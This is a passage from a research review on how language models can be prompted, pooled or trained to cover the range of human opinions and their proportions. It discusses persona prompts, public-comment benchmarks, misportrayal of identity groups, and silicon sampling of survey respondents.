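| Medium | The basic details plus education, income, family, religion and politics, about 60 words in all |
| Full | The medium details plus a life story of about 150 words |

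Yao combined these levels with three ways of collecting answers:

- For single answers, each persona answered once.
- For repeated questioning, each persona answered and then twice received a neutral request for further thoughts.
- For discussions, five personas answered separately, then each contributed twice more after reading what the others had said.

The one-sentence occupation increased the average distance between opinions for all seven models. For most of them, it produced most of the gain from a full biography, and its gain was about 2.5 times that from personality traits, the best of the low-effort measures.

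More detailed personas added little diversity. On Gemini, Kimi and GPT-5.4-mini, opinions were less spread out with the basic demographic description than with the occupation alone. Going from the basic to the medium description changed the average distance by only 0.004. Adding the life story raised the distance again on every model, but with single answers, a full biography still increased it by only 13.6% over no persona.

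In a small blind test, people compared 42 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written using the occupation and the other using the basic description. They judged the occupation answer broader 38.1% of the time and the basic one broader 28.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

Yao suggests that an occupation evokes a wide range of associations, while demographic details push the model towards a stereotype or towards keeping the character consistent. The wording of the prompts may also matter, because in the published examples only the occupation prompt includes an explicit instruction to respond from the persona's perspective.

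With single answers, personas also reduced the average number of opinions per question, from 338 without a persona to 204 with full biographies. In samples of equal size, though, the opinions from the full biographies formed 13% to 61% more groups, so the gain in variety did not come from longer answers.

### Do questioning and discussion reach the same opinions?

Two methods can produce equally varied opinions and still produce different ones. To measure this, Yao grouped similar opinions into clusters and calculated a unique cluster ratio:

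Unique cluster ratio = (clusters from method A with no close match in method B) / (all clusters from method A)

A close match has a cosine similarity above 0.65. If repeated questioning about library fines gives ten clusters, and the discussion has close matches for four of them, the ratio is 60%.

Some clusters will lack a match by chance, even when both samples come from the same method. Yao estimated how many by randomly splitting the plain-prompt answers in half, and found that about 30% of clusters had no match in the other half. Between repeated questioning and discussion, an average of 79% had no match. Yao subtracts the 30% baseline to conclude that about half of each method's clusters are really absent from the other, and recommends running both methods and merging the results.

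The true share could be smaller. Plain-prompt answers are among the least varied in the experiment, so two runs of the same discussion might also differ by more than 30%. Changing the personas had a similar effect to changing the method. When Yao split the 20 personas into four groups of five, 59% to 82% of one group's clusters had no close match in another's. This supports Yao's advice to add personas before adding detail to existing ones.

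Repeated questioning produced more clusters than discussion on all seven models, though neither method was clearly better on average distance. Personas also had less effect in discussions. Full biographies raised the number of clusters by 82% with repeated questioning and 46% with single answers, but only 15% in discussions. Yao attributes this to participants converging once they can read one another's answers. Instructing participants to agree reduced the spread of opinions, but instructing them to disagree did not increase it.

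Yao had no human reference set, so all these results measure spread. A simulated teacher who treats a question about capitalism as one about classrooms would increase the spread, even if no real teacher would answer that way. Yao acknowledges that the measures could give higher scores to off-topic or implausible opinions.

### Personas compared with real public comments

DOCKETBench can test whether personas bring a model closer to what people said. Spangher and colleagues ran each model seven times on every proposed rule and pooled the claims. Each run used a different persona: a company, labour union, advocacy group, expert organisation, government body, law firm or private individual. The table compares the pooled runs with a single run without a persona, for the four models with full results.

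| Model | Coverage | Match rate | Claims written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.0% → 53.8% | 20.5% → 21.0% | 14,584 → 55,358 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4% → 58.7% | 19.6% → 19.8% | 26,139 → 84,490 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% → 60.4% | 18.1% → 20.3% | 29,183 → 92,485 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% → 45.6% | 30.3% → 32.5% | 30,112 → 16,653 |

With personas, coverage rose by 12 to 27 percentage points, while the match rate rose by at most 2.2. Spangher and colleagues attribute the coverage gain mostly to quantity, since four of the five models they tested wrote three to six times as many claims with personas. But Llama 3.3 70B wrote about half as many and still gained 12 points, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Pooling seven runs without personas would show how much the personas contribute.

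The extra coverage also gives officials more claims to check. GPT-5 produced about 166 claims per rule, up from about 52. The number that made the same point as a real claim rose from 8 to roughly 30, while the number of unmatched claims rose from 44 to about 136.

Spangher and colleagues also compared each persona's claims with those of real groups. The claims matched those of the persona's own group 4% to 15% more often than chance, and those of other groups 3% to 7% more often. Telling a model to write as a union therefore did little to make it raise the points unions had raised.

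### Whose side do the models take?

Spangher and colleagues take pairs of model and real claims that address the same point, and define agreement with a group as the share of these pairs in which both claims take the same position. The table shows agreement without personas and with all seven pooled.

| Model | Industry | Government | Labour unions | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59% → 53% | 68% → 61% | 38% → 43% | 57% → 53% |
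| GPT-5 mini | 60% → 56% | 65% → 68% | 48% → 47% | 58% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 68% → 60% | 66% → 65% | 61% → 56% | 66% → 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% → 50% | 47% → 57% | 26% → 44% | 43% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% → 45% | 68% → 48% | 46% → 36% | 53% → 44% |

Without personas, four of the five models agreed least with labour unions, and all five agreed most with government or industry. Personas reduced overall agreement for every model except Llama 3.3 70B and did not consistently increase agreement with the unions. Real commenters agreed with one another 75% of the time.

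Personas differ more than the pooled figures show. GPT-5 agreed with unions 76% of the time when it wrote as a government body, but only 51% when it wrote as a private individual. So a persona can change the model's position, even though it hardly affects the points the model raises.

Much of the gap for unions comes from the subject of their claims. About three quarters of union claims concern safety, and models agree with safety arguments 45% of the time, compared with 62% for procedural ones. If union claims had the same mix of subjects as other groups' claims, agreement with them would rise from 44% to 49%, still below the 54% for the other groups.

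It is less clear that models oppose unions more than people do. The paper's main text says they do, but an appendix concludes that they don't. Human claims from other rules at the same agency agreed with union claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23% to 36% of the time. The appendix seems closer to the evidence, although this comparison includes only 112 union pairs.

The agreement rates also depend on which points the judge model labelled as opposite, and other judges often rejected those labels. When Spangher and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other judges, agreement with unions was still the lowest, but the ranking of the models changed. The low agreement with unions is therefore a firmer finding than any difference between models.

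### How personas misrepresent groups

A persona prompt can produce what outsiders imagine a group thinks. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested this with 3,200 human participants and 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. They collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders asked to imitate them. They then told four models to speak from the perspective of someone with each identity, and checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

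The researchers expected the models to resemble the outsiders because training text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. Most people also don't state their race or disability when they write about immigration, so a model rarely learns which opinions come from which group.

The researchers made 24 comparisons for each identity on the question of what it is like to belong to the group, using six measures on each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the effect was weaker for White people but remained for the other two groups. It did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

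For example, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. This is how an outsider might imagine that blindness shapes someone's view of immigration. A blind person asked the same question is more likely to talk about immigration itself than about their blindness.

All four models also gave less varied answers than the groups' real members did, on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three. In answers about being non-binary, models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while real participants described more varied experiences, including using both "he" and "they".

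Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the flattening to training that rewards likely text. Post-training is a more plausible cause than pre-training, and they suggest it for the GPT models, where the flattening was especially strong.

Two remedies helped a little. Identifying a persona by a name that Americans associate with a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of a label such as "Black man", often brought answers closer to those of Black participants, but helped less for White men and women. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made GPT-4's wording as varied as people's, but only because its answers became incoherent.

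Users who only want a wider range of answers may not need demographic labels. The researchers compared these labels with personality types, political leanings, astrological signs and short random descriptions that mentioned details such as pets and favourite meals. The random descriptions gave the widest coverage on three of the four models. Coverage here means the number of distinct answers, without comparison to a set of human answers, and one of the measures was inflated because models often repeated details from the description. Still, the result fits Yao's finding that a persona can add variety without demographic detail.

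The four models date from 2023, so newer ones may imitate groups better. DOCKETBench, which included GPT-5, found that personas barely helped to predict a group's claims, which supports the concern about accuracy. But it did not compare the output with outsiders' imitations, so it does not show that newer models make the same kind of mistake.

### Personas built from interviews

Spangher and colleagues conclude that models lack information about what a group wants to say, and that instructions can't supply it. Giving GPT-5 facts from real comments raised its match rate more than giving it personas did. By the same reasoning, a persona based on what a real person has said should do better than one based on a demographic label.

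In the best-known test, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as the person interviewed. The model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

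This score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If they repeat 80% of them after two weeks, a score of 85% means the model gets 68% right. Personas with only demographic information scored about 70% on the same scale, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), so the interviews added about 15 points. The interviews also reduced the differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

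The interview format may not be essential. An online index of research on human–AI coevolution lists scores from Park and colleagues' study of 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys and 86% for the two combined. If those figures are right, information about the individual is what matters, and a questionnaire can supply nearly as much of it as a long interview.

These results are compatible with Yao's finding that biographies add little variety. Yao's biographies were short and fictional, so they contained no evidence of what a real person believes. Yao also measured variety rather than accuracy.

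The evidence on the range of arguments is still indirect. A simulation of a librarian could correctly predict that she wants to keep library fines and still give none of her reasons. *Identity from the Outside* therefore describes the survey result as strong evidence about a deliberately narrow part of what makes a simulation faithful. The researchers also caution in Stanford HAI's brief on the study, *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, that such simulations need considerable improvement before people can rely on them. A direct test would ask participants and their simulations to write about the same contested question, then measure how many of the participants' reasons the simulations covered.

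Interviewing 1,052 people for two hours each also takes over 2,100 hours, and someone interested in a single question could ask those people directly. The method makes more sense for an organisation that wants to reuse the interviews for many questions.

A cheaper alternative is to infer personas from data on people's behaviour. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tests such personas by pooling their predicted survey answers within each demographic group and comparing the totals with real responses. This method suits pollsters, but it also doesn't measure the reasons behind the answers.

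### What does pooling models add?

Pooling several models increased coverage in both studies that measured it against human answers. Compared with a single model, coverage rose by roughly 20 points with Kim and colleagues' five models, which were instructed to be diverse, and by roughly 30 points with the eight models in OvertonBench. Pooling personas on one model raised coverage by a similar 12 to 27 points in DOCKETBench.

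In each case the pool also contained more answers, usually several times as many. To isolate the benefit of using different models, researchers would have to compare five models that each answer once with one model that answers five times. Luck could also explain part of the gain in OvertonBench, where some groups contain only a few people. One of eight answers could pass the threshold by chance even if all eight represented the group equally well.

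Pooling would probably help much less with plain prompts, because nearly all the models would make the same main argument.

Another approach trains each model on different text before combining them. In a system called Modular Pluralism, six small models trained on the writing of different communities each comment on a question, and a larger model merges the comments into one answer. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) compared this system with single models in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. On their main test, Modular Pluralism did better than a prompted 20-billion-parameter model but tied with GPT-5.4, which they had prompted to give several perspectives.

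### Training a model for coverage

Fu and colleagues' own method trains a single model to include many perspectives without being asked. It rewards an answer mainly for how many perspectives from a reference list it includes, rather than for how much people like the answer.

The lists come from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with perspectives that a model generated and people reviewed. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and kept 30,781 situations with at least five distinct perspectives each. They first trained the models on 16,000 example answers, each consisting of a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. Reinforcement learning then proceeded in four steps:

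1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. An embedding model compares each listed perspective with the references. Two perspectives match only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity is at least 0.70. Each can be matched only once, so a vague perspective can't get credit for several references.
3. The answer earns up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for following the format.
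4. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose the reference list for library fines has five perspectives. An answer lists four, of which three match different references and the fourth repeats one of the others. The answer earns 1.2 points for its coverage of 3/5 and another 0.1 because three of its four perspectives are distinct.

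Without the small reward for distinct perspectives, answers kept getting longer during training as the model added text to cover more references. But when Fu and colleagues gave this reward the same weight as coverage, the model's score on the test with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

The table shows the main results. The first column gives a separate model's estimates of how strongly each answer implied the reference perspectives, from 0 to 100. The second column gives scores on OvertonBench's questions, from 0 to 1.

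| Model | Reference perspectives | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted for perspectives | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained for coverage | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On the first test, both small models overtook GPT-5.4 after training. But the test perspectives and the training data both came from ValuePrism, so the trained models had learned what kind of perspective the test set contains. ValuePrism's perspectives are about values, rights and duties, while the prompt for the other models asked for historical, technical and future-oriented viewpoints, among others. On OvertonBench, which uses different questions and the views of real participants, the gains were much smaller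 and GPT-5.4 still scored higher.

The training may also favour general perspectives over specific ones. In one published answer about playing video games when there is no work to do, the trained model lists happiness, productivity, autonomy, privacy and several other values. The human arguments that models missed in the Times debates were more often specific, such as raising entrance fees at crowded parks. A model trained on ValuePrism gets no reward for such an argument unless it is on the reference list. Fu and colleagues could address this by using human essays or public comments as references and holding back other people's arguments for testing.

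The OvertonBench scores also depend on a change to the test. The original automated judge predicted how well a whole answer would represent a particular participant, which tends to penalise answers that present several views. Fu and colleagues instead prompted their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for at least one clear perspective that matched the participant's view. An answer gets a 4 if that perspective is prominent enough, even if the rest of the answer conflicts with that view.

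This is a sensible way to measure whether an answer includes a view. The scores in the table can be compared with one another because the same judge scored every model, but not with the human ratings in the original study, because the new judge could give a 4 to a balanced overview that a participant would have given a 3.

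## Does covering the range also give the right proportions?

A complete list of views doesn't show how many people hold each one. Suppose 70% of a town's residents would abolish library fines, 25% would keep them and 5% would cap them. A model asked for a range of views might write one paragraph on each. That would cover all three views, but a reader who took the paragraphs as a sample of the town would think a third of residents wanted a cap, rather than 5%.

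### Measuring the error

Researchers often measure errors of this kind with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two. If P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and M is their average, then:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers also use for the penalty in preference training. Comparing P with Q directly would give an infinite result if the model left out any view that people held. Comparing both with their average avoids this. The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Some papers report the square root instead and call it the Jensen–Shannon distance.

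The table shows the divergence for four possible models of the town.

| Model's shares (abolish / keep / cap) | Views covered | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 25% / 5% | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 75% / 25% / 0% | 2 of 3 | 0.026 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 3 of 3 | 0.137 |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 1 of 3 | 0.169 |

The model that never mentions a cap gets much closer to the true proportions than the one that gives every view equal space. Equal space is only slightly better than giving the majority view every time. The weighted OvertonBench scores don't detect errors in these proportions, because they depend on how many people hold a view but not on how much of the model's output goes to it.

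### Book reviews with the same mix of topics

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, measured both coverage and proportions in book reviews. They chose 100 popular books on Goodreads, a website where readers post reviews, and took 1,500 human reviews of each. The data end in 2017, so no current language model wrote any of them. The analysis had three steps:

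1. A program split the reviews into sentences and grouped sentences about the same book by the similarity of their embeddings. Each group is an aspect, such as remarks about a slow beginning.
2. It described each review by how much of it fell under each aspect.
3. It sorted reviews with a similar mix of aspects into five groups per book, which the researchers call perspectives. One group might dwell on the plot twists, for example, and another on the characters' relationships.

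The researchers built the groups from 1,000 of the human reviews and held back the other 500 for comparison. Five models wrote 100 reviews of each book with a plain prompt, 100 at a higher temperature (1.5 instead of 0.7), and 100 with a different persona for each review. None of the prompts asked for variety. The table shows the share of the human perspectives and aspects that the models covered.

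| Model | Perspectives: plain | Perspectives: higher temperature | Perspectives: personas | Aspects: plain | Aspects: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.9% | 40.8% | 50.4% | 41.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 36.4% | 38.4% | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28.5% | 29.1% | 33.8% | 71.8% | 97.9% |
| OLMo2 1B | 43.4% | 51.6% | 39.5% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| OLMo2 7B | 38.4% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 59.3% | 69.1% |

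The models covered 28.5% to 51.6% of the perspectives, while the held-out human reviews covered 97.6%. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's reviews of a book fell into an average of 1.7 of the five groups, compared with an average of 4.9 for people's reviews.

A higher temperature increased perspective coverage for all five models, though by less than a point for Gemini. Personas helped GPT-4.1 mini most, adding 14.5 points, but coverage fell by about four points for OLMo2 1B. That fall is small compared with the variation between books, so it may be due to chance. OLMo2 1B is the smallest model, and the researchers suggest that only larger models can make good use of a persona.

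With personas, Gemini mentioned nearly every aspect that people did but produced only a third of their perspectives. An aspect counts as covered if one sentence in one review mentions it, so a model can cover all the aspects while most of its reviews discuss the same few. Majer and colleagues found that even when the models included rare aspects and perspectives, they gave them too little space.

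The exact size of the gap depends on some uncertain choices. The researchers fixed the number of perspectives at five and checked those groups less carefully than the aspects. The paper defines a perspective by the shares of a review's aspects, but describes the program as counting them. If the program used counts, long and short reviews would tend to land in different groups, and human reviews probably vary more in length than the models' reviews do. The human figure may also come from all 500 held-out reviews rather than 100. A smaller human sample would miss more groups, but with only five per book, the human figure is unlikely to fall anywhere near 50%.

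A lack of exposure to varied reviews probably doesn't explain this. Majer and colleagues estimate that one collection of web text used to train the OLMo models contains about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, and 77 of the 100 books appear in it.

The star ratings show the problem more simply. For ten of the books, people gave an average of 3.52 stars, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.30. With personas, GPT-4.1 mini gave a nearly identical average of 3.48, but the standard deviation was only 0.70 because it rarely gave very high or very low ratings.

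### Simulated survey respondents agree too much

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 demographic backstories and had it answer questions from a US election survey. The distribution of its answers resembled that of human respondents, and the paper started a field known as silicon sampling. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) points out that Argyle and colleagues did not test whether the model predicted individual people's answers.

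Two later studies were less encouraging, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models' opinions are closer to those of some demographic groups than others. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) showed that simulated answers can misrepresent how much opinions vary, in the whole population and within subgroups.

Newer models still produce too little variation. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 simulate 2,012 participants in a Singapore survey, using 14 demographic details about each. On 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the simulated averages were moderately close to the human ones, typically off by about 0.4 standard deviations. But the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average only 23% to 24% of the human one, and it was smaller on every question.

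On eight questions, the simulated answers did not vary at all. Every simulated participant rated benefits fraud 1 out of 10 (never justifiable), while the human average was 2.51. Careless answers may explain some of the human spread on such questions, but that explanation is less convincing for another of the eight, on which every simulated participant agreed that immigration gives people from poor countries a better living. The model did best on homosexuality, a contested subject in Singapore, reproducing about two thirds of the human spread.

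Simulated people can agree too much within groups and differ too much between them. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

Asking for a single answer probably causes some of this. If 60% of retired nurses want to keep library fines, "keep" is the best guess for each nurse, so a model that always gives its best guess will simulate a hundred nurses who all want to keep them.

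As an alternative, Chen and colleagues had the models give a probability for each answer. They used the same demographic profiles and compared the combined results with the human distribution. On ten questions from a US survey, this reduced the JS divergence from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023, depending on the model. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, it fell from 0.27–0.38 to 0.037–0.046 for three of the four models. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, rarely gave a valid answer in this format. The proportions were much closer to the human ones, but the models still exaggerated the differences between groups.

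### Describing opinions and sampling them

A model can also estimate a whole group's answers without simulating its members. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a group's answers to a multiple-choice question:

- In description, the model states what percentage of the group would choose each option.
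- In sampling, it writes a sequence of 30 answers meant to follow the group's distribution.
- With token probabilities, the researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter as its next token.

The questions came from US and international opinion surveys, plus a new survey on how likely people were to read each of 235 books. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. The distance between the town's shares and those of the model that gives all three views equal space is 0.367. The table shows the average error when the prompt named a group, and lower is better.

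| Model | Description | Sampling | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

All five models had 9% to 44% more error when they sampled from the distribution than when they described it. Without further adjustment, token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which had an error of 0.363.

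Part of the sampling error comes from the small number of draws. Even 30 draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. This could explain a good part of GPT-4's increase, but probably not all of Claude 3 Opus's. It can't explain the poor results for token probabilities, which involve no random draws.

A language model given the correct proportions may still fail to reproduce them. Meister and colleagues told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the probability in the prompt. The model came much closer when asked to state the probability or write a sequence of 30 flips.

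Descriptions are still only estimates, and GPT-4's had an average error of 0.204 on the US opinion questions and the book survey. Crowdworkers who guessed the groups' answers did worse, with an average error of 0.250, but Meister and colleagues consider them a weak standard because people are poor at guessing what supporters of another party think.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found the same advantage for description in three newer open models, using survey questions from 66 countries and regions. The distributions the models described were closer to the human ones than their token probabilities were, mainly because the described shares were more spread out, as people's answers are. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer.

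The described shares were slightly too even. On a scale where 1 means every option has the same share, human answers averaged 0.77, the descriptions 0.83 to 0.87, and token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. Even shares can make a model look better informed than it is. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-best match for one model's described opinions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The researchers attribute this match to Mongolian opinion being almost evenly divided on many questions.

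A model's description of a group's opinions can be accurate without showing how the model would answer as a member of that group. When Liu and colleagues named a group in the prompt, the model's most likely answer differed, on an average of 37% of questions, from the answer it described as most popular.

### Predicting shares directly

Fine-tuning a model on survey data brings its predicted shares closer to those of human groups, as *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. But this requires survey results to train on, which may not exist for a new question.

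*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no survey answers. It uses public population statistics to divide a country into groups by characteristics relevant to the question, such as age and religion. A model writes several viewpoints for each group and predicts a distribution of answers for each viewpoint. The method then averages these predictions. With four small open models and questions from 131 countries, the average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 when the models were asked directly about the country.

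Telling the model to consider several viewpoints before making a single prediction, however, gave less accurate results than asking it directly in seven of eight comparisons. Considering the range of opinion apparently doesn't help a model estimate how common each opinion is.

It is also unclear how well the new method captures who holds which view. Giving every group equal weight usually worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated share of the population. Some of the improvement may therefore come from averaging many predictions, which makes the predicted shares more even. The method did better than models fine-tuned on survey results in three of four comparisons, but a fine-tuned Mistral 7B had the lowest error, at 0.217.

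### Right totals, wrong people

Correct totals can hide large errors about who holds each view. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large US survey. The models did poorly on subgroups, and their answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

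Totals also don't show which opinions go together. Suppose half of a town wants to abolish library fines and half wants longer opening hours. The two halves could be the same people or two separate groups, and a simulation could get both totals right while producing combinations of opinions that hardly anyone holds.

In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested for this with 100 questions from each of two US surveys. They measured how far real respondents were from the most similar simulated one, focusing on the respondents the simulation matched worst. A score of 1 means the simulated people come as close as other real people do, and higher scores are worse. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37.

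A simple program did better than all six. It drew each answer at random from the true shares for that question, ignoring links between questions, and scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. A statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both had access to the human answers, so they are useful as reference points but not as a fair comparison. Adjusting the language models' answers to match the true shares on every question improved their scores to between 1.13 and 1.23, but many real people still had no close match. In other tests, some settings and stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came close to the simple program or beat it, but none beat the statistical model.

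### Asking for the views and their shares

When a model is prompted for variety, the number of times a view appears doesn't measure its popularity. The instruction discourages repetition, so common views appear too rarely. Separate prompts without that instruction return the most typical view too often. Adding persona detail doesn't fix the proportions either, since GPT-5.4 still gave nearly uniform answers with 14 details per person.

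The evidence favours asking for the views first and then for their shares. A user could ask for a diverse set of positions, preferably from several models, and merge the duplicates. A second prompt would then ask what percentage of a named population holds each position, with an "other" option for anything missing. Real results from similar questions are worth including in that prompt, because five such examples improved the estimates of every model except GPT-3.5 in Meister and colleagues' study.

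The prompt also has to define what the percentages measure. A survey respondent picks one option, but a resident can believe both that library fines cost too much to collect and that they are unfair to poor families. Asking how many people agree with each argument will produce percentages that add up to more than 100. Asking for each person's main reason avoids this but makes widely accepted secondary reasons look unpopular.

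Some users need individual answers, for instance to try out a questionnaire. Meister and colleagues recommend having the model describe the distribution and a separate program draw answers from it. This gives the right spread on a single question if the description is accurate. With several questions, drawing each answer independently would lose the links between a person's opinions, so the method is better for estimating answers to single questions than for simulating whole people.

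These studies all used fixed answer options, so nobody has yet shown that the procedure works for arguments the model has listed itself. A view missing from the list can at best be counted under "other". If the estimates are too even, as Liu and colleagues found for survey answers, the model will also overstate support for the rare views it does list. In the library example, it might put support for a cap at 15% instead of 5%, and only a short poll of residents would reliably reveal the error.
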